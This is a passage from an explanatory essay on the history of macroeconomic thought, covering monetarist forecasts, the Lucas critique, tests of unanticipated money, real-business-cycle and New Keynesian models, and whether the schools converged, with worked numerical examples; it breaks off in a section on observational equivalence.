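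The Fed had given most attention to M1, which is currency plus checking deposits. M1 velocity had risen by roughly 3 percent a year for about three decades, but in the early 1980s it began to fall. The Fed stopped using M1 to guide policy in the autumn of 1982 and gradually returned to setting interest rates. During 1986 M1 grew by about 17 percent and total spending by about 5 percent, so velocity fell by about a tenth.

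Because money was growing rapidly, Milton Friedman told *Wall Street Journal* readers in September 1983 that a surge of inflation was likely the next year. Inflation rose to 4.3 percent in 1984, then fell to 3.6 percent in 1985 and 1.9 percent in 1986. The Shadow Open Market Committee, a group of monetarists who had monitored the Fed since 1973, made the same mistake. Benjamin Friedman (1988), a Harvard economist unrelated to Milton, points out in *Lessons on Monetary Policy from the 1980s* that the fastest money growth since the Second World War lasted half a decade and coincided with the greatest postwar fall in inflation.

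These forecasts were a much harder test than the 1963 contest because Milton Friedman made them in public before the outcome was known. *The relative stability of monetary velocity and the investment multiplier*, a 1990 thesis from Virginia Tech, repeated the 1963 test on data for 1959 to 1986 and again found money the more stable influence on consumption. But money and consumption both grew for most of those years, and two growing series can stay highly correlated even when forecasts of one from the other are badly wrong.

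### The monetarist explanation

Monetarists blame the break on changes in banking. Deregulation allowed banks throughout the country to pay interest on checking accounts from 1981, so people began to keep savings in accounts that counted as M1. Hetzel explains that M1 then began to grow faster when the economy was weak, because banks were slower than money-market funds to change their rates. Suppose a fund pays 9 percent and a checking account pays 5. When the economy weakens, the fund's rate falls to 6 while the bank's stays at 5 for a time. The fund's advantage shrinks from four points to one, and many savers move their money to the bank. M1 jumps, although they have no plan to spend more. This made M1 a misleading guide to policy.

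The explanation is plausible, and economists can check it against deposit rates and flows between accounts. It is less convincing as a defense of the forecasts, because the new accounts were already two years old when Milton Friedman predicted the surge, and he still relied on money growth. In 1968 he had also thought that the choice of a particular measure of money mattered much less than sticking to one. This was wrong because M1 stopped being a reliable guide to spending in the early 1980s, while the broader M2 remained one until the early 1990s. *The Relationship of Money and Income* (1986), from the Chicago Fed, adds that economists had also seriously doubted the stability of velocity in the 1970s, before the new accounts spread.

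Hetzel argues that people's demand for liquidity, meaning assets they can readily spend, may have stayed stable even though M1 and M2 no longer measured liquidity well. This defense is hard to refute on its own, because any failure of a money measure could be blamed on the measure rather than the theory. To test it, a monetarist has to specify a better measure in advance.

Bordo supports the Divisia index, which William Barnett introduced in 1980. An ordinary money total counts every dollar equally. The Divisia index weights each type of money by the interest its holders give up by not owning a safe asset such as a Treasury bill. Cash gets a large weight because it pays no interest, and an account that pays almost the market rate gets a very small one. Savings that move into interest-bearing accounts therefore raise the index much less than they raise M1. Bordo and John Duca used the index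 to estimate a stable velocity relation for 1984 to 2023, after correcting for changes in regulation and financial technology. They made these corrections with hindsight, so the relation's later performance is better evidence. Given the money growth that occurred from early 2023 to mid-2025, the relation predicted that total spending would grow by an average of 6.3 percent a year, but it grew by 5.3 percent.

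### What survived

Bordo, who now sits on the Shadow Open Market Committee, concedes that interest rates have replaced money targets and that mainstream economists have forgotten Friedman's monetarism, but he argues that much of it survives under other names. Most economists accept that monetary policy cannot permanently hold unemployment below its natural rate, that central banks are responsible for inflation over the long run, and that predictable policy works better than improvisation. But the rules economists now recommend set an interest rate, and money plays no direct part in the standard New Keynesian model. Hetzel goes further than Bordo in one respect, writing that when the Fed sets an interest rate, the economy determines the quantity of money, so nobody can usefully rebuild monetarism around the equation of exchange.

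Bordo still wants central banks to watch money growth as a cross-check on their interest rate policy. Germany's Bundesbank and the Swiss National Bank kept money targets until the end of the twentieth century, and the European Central Bank gave money a formal role in its strategy when it began work in 1999. Bordo sees the rapid growth of every measure of money in 2020 and 2021 as a warning of the inflation that followed. But a cross-check is useful only if it gives few false alarms, and M1 gave a serious one in the mid-1980s. A central bank would therefore need to decide in advance which measure to watch and how much growth in it should change its interest rate decisions.

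## The new classical and real-business-cycle case

Friedman argued that faster money growth lowers unemployment for a time because workers judge wage offers by old prices, and he thought they might take decades to catch up fully. In the 1970s Robert Lucas, Thomas Sargent and other new classical economists asked why people would keep making a mistake that costs them money.

### Rational expectations

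Economists had usually assumed that people expect whatever inflation they have recently seen. If inflation rises by one percentage point every year, people who expect last year's rate will guess one point too low each time and never learn. Rational expectations, which John Muth proposed in 1961, rules out this error. It assumes that people forecast as well as the economist's own model would, given the information they have. They can still be wrong, but their mistakes average out to zero, and nobody could have predicted them from what was known at the time.

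Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), denied that this assumption gives people an unnatural ability to see through policy. He meant it to apply to policies that follow a pattern people have had time to learn. He admitted that in many periods people had not had that time, and said that the estimated Phillips curve would then drift in ways economists could not predict far ahead. This admission makes the assumption more plausible but also harder to test.

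### The Lucas critique

The 1976 paper also contains the argument that economists now call the Lucas critique. The equations of a large Keynesian model describe decisions, such as how much households spend and firms invest. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on policy. A new policy therefore changes the equations, and a simulation that holds them fixed can be wrong even if they fit past data perfectly.

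Lucas's main example is a temporary investment tax credit, which cuts taxes for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits as if firms expected each one to last forever. But a government fighting a slump wants firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they buy now.

With Lucas's figures, a $100 machine loses 15 percent of its value in a year and ties up money that could earn 14 percent, so using it for a year costs $29. A permanent credit of 10 percent cuts the price of new machines to $90, but it also lowers what the firm's own machine will be worth next year, so the yearly cost falls by only a tenth, to $26.10. If each credit instead lasts one year and the gap between credits averages five years, a firm that buys during the credit pays $90 for a machine worth $85 a year later, and the year's use costs $17.60. Without the credit,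 it costs $30.70, slightly more than $29 because a new credit might reduce the machine's resale value. The temporary credit therefore saves the firm $13.10, about 4.5 times the $2.90 saved by the permanent one. Lucas found the same ratio for the effect on the amount of equipment firms want, and a ratio of about 7 if credits come and go almost every year.

Lucas added that the standard equations overstate the effect of a temporary income tax surcharge, which Keynesians had conceded after the surcharge of 1968. They treated this as a fault in one equation, but Lucas thought every equation involving expectations had it.

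He did not deny that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them to offset recent errors, which works whatever causes the equations to drift. He therefore argued that a good forecasting record is not evidence that a model's policy advice is sound.

The critique shows that equations can shift when policy changes, but not how far. In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, a 1978 conference paper published in edited form in 1979, Lucas and Sargent accepted that the size of the shift was an empirical question. Keynesian model builders looked for such shifts and generally concluded that other things had caused stagflation.

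### Why only surprises should matter

If people forecast well and prices adjust freely, it is not obvious why money and output should move together at all. Lucas's explanation was that sellers have limited information. A baker sees the price of bread immediately but learns about other prices later. If bread sells for 3 percent more than she expected, it may have become more valuable compared with other goods, which is a reason to bake more. Or all prices may have risen, which is not. In Lucas's model she relies on experience to divide the surprise between the two:

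share treated as a change in relative prices = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the baker treats 1.5 points of the 3 as a real gain and bakes more. If σ² is nine times τ², she treats only 0.3 points as real and hardly responds.

When the central bank creates more money than people expected, all sellers make the same mistake at once and output rises. If sellers expected the money, they have already allowed for it and output does not change. Lucas and Sargent concluded that no systematic monetary policy can raise average output above what a fixed growth rate for money would produce, because a central bank cannot exceed expectations on average over a whole business cycle. Friedman had recommended a fixed growth rate for a different reason, the Fed's poor timing.

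The formula also implies that output should respond less to changes in spending in countries with erratic prices. Lucas tested this on eighteen countries in 1973 and found that it held. But most of the contrast came from Argentina and Paraguay. The finding also does not favor his theory over sticky-price theories, which predict the same pattern because firms change their prices more often when inflation is high.

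### The verdict on Keynesian models

Lucas and Sargent wrote that the 1970s had been an unplanned but decisive test of the Keynesian models. According to them, the models of the late 1960s predicted that the United States could sustain 4 percent unemployment with 4 percent inflation. Policy then had an inflationary bias for a decade, which should have produced the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s. Instead it produced the highest since the 1930s. They called this "econometric failure on a grand scale" and said that Keynesian policy advice had no sounder scientific basis than the advice of noneconomists.

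The evidence refuted the fixed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it did much less damage to the amended Phillips curve, which most Keynesians had adopted by 1978. Lucas and Sargent replied that adding or changing a few equations was futile because the models still treated expectations arbitrarily. That is an objection to method, so a decade of bad inflation figures cannot establish it. Cochrane (2014) reports in *Lucas and Sargent Revisited* that the economist Simon Wren-Lewis has raised a similar doubt about whether their case rested on the empirical failure or on the critique of method.

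Lucas and Sargent did not expect many Keynesians to convert. They wrote that a theoretical framework is always broader than any particular set of equations, so its supporters can hope to find a better set. They also admitted that their own side had no model as detailed as the large Keynesian ones.

### Testing the claim about unexpected money

Robert Barro made the claim testable in 1977 by splitting money growth into expected and unexpected parts. *Unanticipated Money and Economic Activity* (Barro and Rush, 1980) updates the work. Barro predicted each year's money growth from growth in the two previous years, unemployment in the previous year, and federal spending compared with its normal level, and he counted the part the equation did not predict as the surprise. In the data for 1946 to 1977, a surprise of one percentage point raised output by about 1 percent in the same year, 1.2 percent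 in the next and 0.4 percent in the third.

The claim also requires that expected money have no effect. To test this, Barro compared how well the equations fit with and without the restriction that only surprises matter. A test statistic above the threshold means the restriction worsens the fit by more than chance would readily explain.

| Equations estimated together | Test statistic | Threshold (5 percent level) |
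|---|---|---|
| Money, unemployment, output | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| The same, with federal purchases replacing a conscription variable | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| Money, prices | 66.8 | 23.7 |
| Money, unemployment, output, prices | 122.2 | 43.8 |

The claim passed for unemployment and output but failed badly once prices were included. Barro said the price equation needed more work and suggested money growth might be reacting to prices. The comfortable pass in the first row depended on a measure of military conscription, which several economists had doubted belonged in the equations. When Barro used federal purchases instead, the claim only just passed.

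Mishkin found other weaknesses in Barro's tests in *Does Anticipated Monetary Policy Matter*, a 1980 working paper published as a journal article in 1982. Barro's forecasts of money used the current year's federal spending, which nobody could have fully known at the time of the forecast. He also estimated the surprises first and then treated them as known, which can make the test statistics misleading. And he let surprises affect output for only about two years.

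Mishkin forecast money using only past information, with quarterly data for 1954 to 1976. When he let the effects last seven quarters, his results were close to those of Barro and Rush. The claim passed for output and narrowly failed for unemployment. When he allowed longer delays, the data strongly rejected it, and unexpected money no longer had a larger effect than expected money. He argued that including unnecessary delays only weakens a test, while leaving out necessary ones invalidates it. That is a good reason to give more weight to the result with longer delays, although estimating them uses up a lot of data in a sample of 92 quarters. In *Does Anticipated Aggregate Demand Policy Matter* (1981) he reached the same conclusion with total spending or inflation in place of money. Robert Gordon's *New Evidence That Fully Anticipated Monetary Changes Influence Real Output After All* also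 rejected the pure version of the claim.

Lucas and Sargent had noted that data from an economy with unchanging policy cannot in general distinguish their view from the Keynesian one. Defenders of the theory could still have used this point to argue that the evidence was not decisive, but few did. It was also hard to see how confusion about money and prices could cause a recession lasting a year or more, since governments publish figures on both within weeks. *Lucas on the Lucasian Transformation of Macroeconomics* (De Vroey, 2010) describes the next step as Lucas passing the baton to Kydland and Prescott.

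### A business cycle without money

In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), Kydland and Prescott kept rational expectations and flexible prices but left out money. Their model is a forerunner of today's DSGE models, in which optimizing households and firms respond to random shocks. Its core is a production function such as

output = A × capital^(1/3) × hours^(2/3)

The term A stands for technology, meaning how much the economy can produce from given amounts of capital and labor. It rises and falls at random, and each change lasts for some time.

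Suppose productivity, A, rises by 1 percent. Wages rise too, and because workers expect them to return to normal eventually, they work more now and plan to rest later. If hours rise by 0.6 percent, output rises by about 1.4 percent. Households prefer steady consumption, so they save much of the extra income. If consumption is 80 percent of output and rises by 0.7 percent, investment must rise by about 4.2 percent. The new capital raises output in later years, so the boom outlasts the rise in A. A fall in A has the opposite effects. In this model, the resulting recession is the best response to bad conditions, and a government that tried to prevent it would make people worse off.

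Kydland and Prescott chose most of the model's parameters from outside evidence, such as labor's share of national income and the average return on capital, instead of estimating them from the fluctuations they wanted to explain. This method is called calibration. They then simulated the model, removed the slow trend from both the simulated and the actual data, and compared the size of the fluctuations. In the model, consumption varied less than output and investment varied much more, as they do in the United States. Hours worked varied only about half as much as in the data. In 1985 Gary Hansen reduced this gap by assuming that people work either full time or not at all.

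The model also matched the size of output fluctuations, but Kydland and Prescott had set the size of the technology shocks to make it do so.

Nakamura and Steinsson see a lasting benefit in this method because later researchers can check any new model against the same statistics, whereas a measure of one model's fit is of little use for judging another. They also point out that calibration doesn't produce standard errors, which would show how precise the match is. Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* quotes a harsher view from the economist Roger Farmer, who says that time-series data overwhelmingly reject the models Prescott favored and that Prescott's followers dismissed such tests by saying that all models are wrong.

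### The Solow residual

To find out how much of the cycle technology causes, Prescott needed to measure technology shocks independently. In 1986 he used the Solow residual, which is output growth minus the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose that in a recession output falls 2 percent, hours fall 1.5 percent and the stock of capital stays the same. If labor's share is two thirds, the residual is

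−2 − (2/3 × −1.5) − (1/3 × 0) = −1 percent

A real-business-cycle economist would say that technology got 1 percent worse. But firms leave machines idle in a recession. If they used their capital 3 percent less, the last term becomes 1/3 × −3, and

−2 + 1 + 1 = 0

Technology then did not change. The residual would also be zero if capital use stayed the same but firms kept their workers and each did 1.5 percent less work per hour. A fall in demand can therefore produce a negative residual without any change in technology.

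Using the residual, Prescott estimated that technology shocks caused more than half of postwar fluctuations, with a best estimate of about 75 percent. Paul Romer's *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016) gives the figure as 84 percent, following Lucas's 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Romer attributes Lucas's endorsement to loyalty between friends. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either. John Cochrane calculated in 1994 that the estimate was only about 1.2 times its standard error. At 84 percent, the standard error would be 70 points, so the usual margin of two standard errors would cover everything from 0 to 100 percent. Other methods Cochrane reviewed gave estimates from zero to about 80 percent.

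### Summers against Prescott

Lawrence Summers attacked Prescott's conclusions in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* in 1986, and Prescott replied in the same issue. Summers first questioned the calibrated numbers. Prescott had assumed that households spend a third of their time working, but another study implied a sixth. He had also assumed an average real interest rate of 4 percent, which Summers thought much too high. Prescott answered that a third was right after subtracting sleep and personal care. The more important number was how readily people work more when wages are temporarily high. Studies of individuals usually found a weak response, but the model required a strong one. Prescott could answer with Hansen's assumption that jobs are all-or-nothing, because total hours can then vary a great deal even if each worker is reluctant to change their hours.

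Summers also asked what the shocks were. Nobody could name the technical setbacks that had caused the postwar recessions, and he thought the residual mostly reflected firms holding on to underused workers. Paul Romer repeats a colleague's story that Prescott, asked at a student's oral examination what the shocks were, answered, "They're that traffic out there." Prescott used the residual to measure the shocks, and later suggested with Hansen that changes in laws and regulations could make an economy less productive. That is possible, but the school never matched particular regulations to particular recessions.

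Critics also complained that Prescott had compared only quantities with the data and ignored prices. He and Rajnish Mehra had shown in 1985 that a model of this type could not explain why stocks had earned so much more than safe assets. Prescott maintained that a model built to answer one question need not answer another. This is reasonable in general, but here the same assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption drive both saving and the returns on assets.

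Finally, Summers argued that trade breaks down in a depression, when workers want jobs and firms want customers but they fail to make deals. Real-business-cycle models do not include this failure. Prescott's estimate covered only the postwar decades, and Lucas suggested that the theory applies when the central bank does its job, which would also exclude the 1930s.

Summers made the stronger argument about the shocks, because the Solow residual is not evidence of technical decline unless economists correct it for idle workers and machines.

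### Do hours rise when technology improves?

Jordi Galí avoided using the residual in 1999. He assumed that only technology can change output per hour permanently, since a boom in demand may make people work harder but the effect fades. In American data, he found that hours worked fell after a permanent rise in productivity. In the movements he attributed to other causes, output and hours rose together, as they usually do. If he is right, technology cannot be the main source of business cycles, because hours rise in nearly every boom.

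Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson made the same assumption about productivity as Galí in 2003, but found that hours rose after technology improved. They used the level of hours per person, while Galí had used the growth rate of hours. If hours per person tend to return to a fixed average, using growth rates discards information and can make hours appear to fall when they don't. If hours per person drift for other reasons, such as the aging of the population, using levels can make the drift look like an effect of technology. Christiano and his coauthors showed that if their version were correct, a researcher using growth rates would probably have found Galí's result. They thought it less likely that a researcher using levels would have found their result if Galí's version were correct.

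Two later findings favor Galí. John Fernald showed that long swings in hours coincided with the slowdown in productivity growth in the 1970s and its recovery in the 1990s. When he allowed for those breaks, hours fell in the levels version too. In 2006, Susanto Basu, Fernald and Miles Kimball corrected the Solow residual for how intensively firms used workers and machines. They also found that hours fell at first, without relying on Galí's assumption about the long run. But Nakamura and Steinsson warn that such evidence depends heavily on the assumptions used to identify the shocks.

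Even a fall in hours did not force anyone to accept sticky prices. Neville Francis and Valerie Ramey showed in 2005 that a flexible-price model can produce one if people are slow to change their consumption habits and firms find it costly to change investment quickly.

### What survived

Few macroeconomists now believe that technology shocks cause most recessions, or that monetary policy has almost no effect on output. Paul Romer regards the Fed's disinflation under Volcker as the cleanest test of the claim about monetary policy. The federal funds rate minus inflation rose from about zero to about 5 percent, and unemployment rose from 6.3 percent before the first of the two recessions to 10.8 percent in the second.

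The school's method did much better. Most academic models still start from households and firms that plan ahead with rational expectations, and economists still use these models to simulate different policy rules. Cochrane argues that flexible prices were never central to the program, so New Keynesians who added sticky prices and kept everything else were continuing it. That reading is generous to the school, because its distinctive policy advice depended on flexible prices. But Lucas's advice that policymakers should take citizens into their confidence did not need that assumption and survived, and central banks now explain their intentions at length.

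Paul Romer thinks even the method has failed by its own standard. Lucas and Sargent had criticized Keynesians for basing their results on assumptions that had no independent support. Romer calls calibration the same practice under a new name, and says the old Keynesians at least stated their assumptions openly.

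## The New Keynesian case and the claim that the schools merged

Lucas and Sargent concluded that a central bank cannot steer output with a policy people understand, but their conclusion required prices and wages to adjust freely. The New Keynesians accepted rational expectations but denied that prices and wages adjust freely. In 1977 Stanley Fischer showed that if unions and firms sign two-year wage contracts, the central bank can stabilize output even with a policy everyone knew in advance. It can respond to events that happen after the signing, while the old contracts still bind the unions and firms.

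### Why firms leave prices alone

Firms can change most of their prices whenever they like, so the New Keynesians had to explain why firms often don't. In 1985 Gregory Mankiw, and separately George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, argued that a firm with some market power loses very little by keeping a price that is slightly wrong.

Suppose each unit costs a firm $20, and the number it sells in a month is 100 minus its price in dollars. Its best price is $60, at which it sells 40 units and makes a profit of $1,600. Then demand weakens, and it can sell only 95 minus its price. The best price is now $57.50, which gives a profit of about $1,406. If the firm stays at $60, it sells 35 units and makes $1,400, about $6 less. Unlike Lucas's baker, the firm understands its situation, but if new labels and managers' time would cost $10 and it expects demand to recover within the month, it leaves the price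 alone. Its sales then fall by an eighth, twice as much as if it had cut the price.

The firm needs market power because in a perfectly competitive market it would lose all its customers to cheaper rivals. Market power also explains why firms are willing to serve extra customers in a boom, since each sale at $60 still brings in far more than it costs the firm.

The argument is weaker when costs fall along with demand. If the unit cost dropped to $15, the best price would be $55, and keeping it at $60 would reduce the firm's profit by $25 a month. Small costs of changing prices can therefore explain a long recession only if wages and other costs are also slow to fall, and most New Keynesian models assume they are.

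### The three equations

Most models leave out the firm's decision about when to change its price. They use a shortcut that Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983, in which firms are picked at random to reset their prices. If a third of firms are picked each quarter, a price lasts three quarters on average. A firm setting a new price has to consider its costs over the whole life of that price, so expected inflation affects the price it sets today.

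Blanchard (2008), in *The State of Macro*, describes the small model that economists built on this assumption. It has one equation each for spending, inflation and the interest rate. In a common form, they are:

output gap = expected output gap − σ × (interest rate − expected inflation − natural rate)

inflation = β × expected inflation + κ × output gap

interest rate = normal rate + 1.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

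The output gap is the percentage difference between actual output and what output would be if all prices were flexible. The expected values are for the next quarter.

In the spending equation, households save more when the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) is above its natural level. With σ equal to 1, a real rate one percentage point above that level for a year lowers spending at the start of that year by 1 percent. Households in the model plan so far ahead that a promise of the same high rate for one year, five years from now, would lower spending today by just as much, which few economists believe.

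In the inflation equation, β is the weight firms give to the next quarter, usually about 0.99. The slope κ measures how much inflation rises when output is above its flexible-price level. It depends on how long prices last and on how fast costs rise with output:

κ = (1 − θ)(1 − βθ)/θ × (percentage rise in costs when output rises 1 percent)

where θ is the share of firms that keep their price each quarter. If θ is two thirds and costs rise by 0.15 percent, κ is about 0.026 for quarterly inflation, or 0.1 when inflation is stated as an annual rate. If prices last two quarters instead of three, κ is three times as large.

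The third equation is a version of the rule John Taylor proposed in 1993. When inflation rises, the central bank raises its interest rate by more than inflation rose, so the real rate goes up and spending falls.

In the New Keynesian model, a central bank can keep output at its flexible-price level simply by keeping inflation constant, even after a change in technology or the price of oil. Blanchard and Jordi Galí called this the "divine coincidence." It no longer holds if workers resist cuts in real wages. A rise in the oil price can then cause heavy unemployment if the central bank keeps inflation constant, so it may be better to let inflation rise for a while.

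### What a small slope implies

Suppose inflation rises from 2 to 8 percent while output goes from its flexible-price level to 2 percent above it. Expected inflation depends partly on the output gaps that firms expect later, so those gaps also affect current inflation. In the table, firms are assumed to expect the gap to shrink by a fifth each quarter, and κ is for annual inflation.

| κ | Inflation due to this quarter's gap (points) | Inflation due to present and expected gaps (points) | Left to explain, out of 6 points |
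|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

With a slope of 0.1, an economist has to attribute five of the six points to something other than strong demand. Either people no longer believe in the 2 percent target, or there was a price shock, like the supply shocks in the amended Phillips curve. Economists calculate the shock as whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained, so an error in the slope becomes an error in the shock. If the true slope is 0.6 and the economist uses 0.1, the calculation produces a price shock of nearly five points that never happened. Blanchard warned of this in 2008. The error matters for policy because a central bank should usually fight inflation that comes from excess demand but may choose to wait out a price shock.

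In 2022, Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated the slope of the Phillips curve from differences among American states. They found that it was small even in the early 1980s and concluded that inflation fell under Volcker mostly because people changed their expectations of long-run monetary policy.

The inflation equation also contains no past inflation, so in the model, if everyone believed a central bank's promise to bring inflation down, it would fall immediately and nobody would lose a job. Actual inflation adjusts much more slowly, and Blanchard considers the equation strongly at odds with the data. To fix this, modelers often assume that firms that miss their chance to reset a price still raise it in line with past inflation. But every price in such a model changes every quarter, while observed prices often stay the same for months.

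### The evidence for sticky prices

New Keynesians can point first to data on prices. In 2004 Mark Bils and Peter Klenow used the records behind the US consumer price index to show that half of prices last less than 4.3 months. Nakamura and Steinsson later excluded temporary sales and found that sellers change only about 9 to 12 percent of regular prices in a typical month. So prices are sticky, but how long they last depends heavily on whether a sale counts as a change.

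Sticky individual prices don't guarantee a sticky price level. If a tenth of firms raise their prices by 10 percent each, the average rises by 1 percent, just as it would if every firm raised its price by 1 percent. This can happen when firms choose when to change their prices, because the firms that do so are those whose prices are furthest from where they should be. Mikhail Golosov and Robert Lucas built a model with this feature in 2007 and found that money had only small and brief effects on output. The Calvo assumption rules out this result by making the timing random. It also treats θ as fixed, although firms change prices more often when inflation is high. By Lucas's own critique, a model with a fixed θ is unreliable for studying a large change in inflation.

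The other main evidence is how the economy responds to monetary shocks. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans published the best-known study in 2005. They estimated how the federal funds rate normally responds to the economy and treated the remaining movements as shocks, assuming that a shock does not affect output or inflation until the next quarter. They then traced how the economy responded to these shocks and chose the parameters of a New Keynesian model to match those responses as closely as possible.

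Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018), in *On DSGE Models*, updated the exercise with data for 1951 to 2008. After an unexpected rate cut, output, consumption and investment rise gradually and then fall back, while inflation rises only a little. The shape was much the same in most of the 700 variants they report, which used different starting dates and numbers of lags. Their version of the model fits the pattern when firms change prices every 2.3 quarters on average and wages change about once a year, which is compatible with the price records.

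The rise in output counts against real-business-cycle models, as Nakamura and Steinsson argue. The close fit of the New Keynesian model is weaker evidence, because its builders added features to obtain it. In the basic model, consumption jumps as soon as the rate falls, so they assumed that households get used to a level of consumption and change it slowly. They also made it costly for firms to change investment quickly. Independent evidence supports both assumptions, but the builders included them to produce the gradual response.

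The model's fit also depends more on sticky wages than on sticky prices. When Christiano and colleagues made only wages flexible, the model fitted much worse. In the 2005 study, making prices flexible while wages stayed sticky hardly worsened the fit. The results therefore support the claim that something in the economy adjusts slowly, but they don't show that prices are the main source of the delay.

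### The model that central banks took up

Frank Smets of the European Central Bank and Raf Wouters of the National Bank of Belgium extended the 2005 model to account for all the movements in the main economic series, not only those that follow a monetary shock. They built it first for the euro area. *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007) describes the American version, which has fourteen equations and covers 1966 to 2004. It explains seven quarterly series: output, consumption, investment, hours worked, wages, prices and the federal funds rate.

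Seven kinds of shock drive the model. They affect productivity, the efficiency of investment, the risk premium households require on assets, government and other outside spending, interest rate policy, price markups, and wage markups. A markup is the margin by which a price exceeds the cost of production, or a wage exceeds the lowest wage workers would accept.

Smets and Wouters estimated the model by Bayesian methods. They started with a prior, a range of plausible values, for most parameters and updated it using the data. For example, their prior for the average time between price changes centered on six months, and the data raised the estimate to about nine. Their estimate of how readily people work more when wages rise stayed close to the prior, so the data added little. They fixed five other parameters in advance, three of them because the data could not determine them.

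To see which frictions mattered, Smets and Wouters weakened them one at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted. Sticky prices and sticky wages were equally important, in contrast to the 2005 result. Raising prices in line with past inflation mattered little. Demand shocks explained much of the short-run movement in output, and productivity and wage markups explained most of the movement over longer periods.

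In Smets and Wouters's model, inflation came mostly from price markup shocks in the short run and wage markup shocks in the long run. This is the small-slope problem in a full-sized model, since a markup shock is the part of a price or wage change that the other equations do not explain. They also found, as Galí had, that hours worked fall after productivity improves. Hours fell even in the flexible-price version of their model, which supports Francis and Ramey's point that the fall is not evidence of sticky prices.

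The model's forecasts competed well with those of purely statistical methods, which helped its reputation. Whelan (2016), in *The Smets-Wouters Model*, notes that the ECB and other central banks have used models like it for policy analysis. By 2008 Sweden's Riksbank had a model of this type and Norway's central bank was developing one. The Fed's main model was older and belonged to the Keynesian tradition of the 1960s, though its builders had added rational expectations as an option.

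### Did the schools merge?

Woodford (2008) argued in *Convergence in Macroeconomics* that these models had ended the old disputes about method. He wrote that economists now agreed that a model should start from the decisions of households and firms, allow expectations to change with policy, and be compared with data. He described the result as a synthesis in which each school had won some arguments and lost others.

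| School | What economists kept | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Keynesian | Estimated models of short-run fluctuations, the Phillips curve and active policy | Loosely justified equations and the idea that supply follows a smooth trend |
| Monetarist | The central bank's responsibility for inflation | Money targets and doubts about modeling the short run |
| New classical and real-business-cycle | Optimizing households and firms, rational expectations and technology shocks | Flexible prices and the claim that monetary policy can't stabilize output |

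V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan replied that New Keynesian models were not yet useful for policy analysis. They accepted that economists had largely converged on method, but they objected to the content of the models, especially some of the shocks in Smets and Wouters's model.

One of their main examples was the wage markup shock. Suppose wages rise and people work less. Unions may have gained bargaining power, in which case output is too low and the central bank has reason to support it. Or people may have come to value leisure more, in which case the fall in hours is what they want and the bank should accept it. Smets and Wouters had themselves mentioned both readings and noted that the choice affects the model's estimate of potential output. The seven data series alone aren't enough to determine which reading is right.

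Woodford answered that policymakers have to make decisions, and that a provisional model is better than none. That is a good argument for using models, but central banks had others to choose from. One economist surveyed for Blanchard's *Convergence?* (2025) still prefers older, more loosely derived models for practical policy work.

Chatelain and Ralf (2017), in *Publish and Perish*, doubt that evidence produced the synthesis. They describe it as a bargain that leading figures in two of the schools struck between 1992 and 1997. Real-business-cycle theorists accepted sticky prices and New Keynesians accepted random shocks to productivity, after each side had refused to for ten years or more. Chatelain and Ralf point out that anyone could see by 1982 that prices were sticky and that Volcker's policy had affected output. The timing is a strong argument against a simple story in which facts forced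 agreement. The large studies of individual prices and the 2005 model also came after the bargain. But evidence on the effects of monetary shocks did accumulate in the early 1990s, so the facts may have helped without deciding the matter.

Agreement does not prove that the shared model is right. Blanchard wrote in August 2008 that "the state of macro is good," a few weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Banks had almost no role in the standard models. Christiano and colleagues explain that earlier postwar recessions in the United States and western Europe had not seemed closely tied to finance, and that adding credit problems to the models had barely changed their results.

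The schools converged on method, but much less on what causes recessions. Smets and Wouters classify a shock to the efficiency of investment as a demand shock. Woodford classifies it as a technology shock, and on his classification technology explains about half of the movement in output in Smets and Wouters's model at a horizon of ten quarters. *Investment Shocks and Business Cycles*, a 2007 paper that estimated a model of the same type, identified investment shocks as the main source of fluctuations. Using the same equations, a Keynesian could interpret such a shock as a change in businesses' willingness to invest, and a real-business-cycle theorist could interpret it as better machines.

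Blanchard reported in 2025 that 17 of the 27 economists who answered his survey saw broad convergence, and 24 thought sticky prices or wages were essential to explaining fluctuations. He called "technological" and "demand" shocks placeholders for unidentified causes. He also called two of the three equations in the small model "obviously false," though he still values the model as a base for better ones. He thinks most stickiness comes from wages rather than prices, and that economists are still some way from understanding how inflation relates to activity. If he is right, economists who share a method can still disagree about κ, and therefore about how much of a burst of inflation to attribute to demand.

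## Why the same data can fit rival models

Collecting more data can settle a disagreement about a number such as κ only if different values of that number imply different data. Two theories are observationally equivalent when they imply the same pattern in the available data. More data of the same kind then cannot show which theory is right. Economists who hold the two theories may still give opposite policy advice, because a new policy would put the economy in conditions that the data do not cover.

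### A central bank that reacts to the economy

Suppose output depends on the interest rate and on a disturbance, which stands for everything else that affects spending, such as business confidence:

y = e − 0.5r

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, e is the disturbance, and r is the number of percentage points by which the interest rate exceeds its usual level. Raising the rate by one percentage point lowers output by half a percent. The central bank observes e, but economists who study the data later do not.

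If the bank raises the rate by one point for each point of e, then r = e and y = 0.5e = 0.5r. A regression of output on the interest rate has a slope of +0.5, so higher rates appear to raise output. The slope of 0.66 in the figures for 2008 arose in the same way. If the bank reacts twice as strongly, then r = 2e and y = e − e = 0. Monetary policy has then removed every fluctuation in output, but the regression shows no effect, so an economist might conclude that the policy is useless.

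Now suppose a skeptic believes that interest rates have no effect on output at all, so that y = e, and that the bank raises the rate by two points for each point of e. Then y is again 0.5r, exactly as in the first case. In both accounts

slope = effect of the interest rate + 1 / (strength of the bank's reaction)

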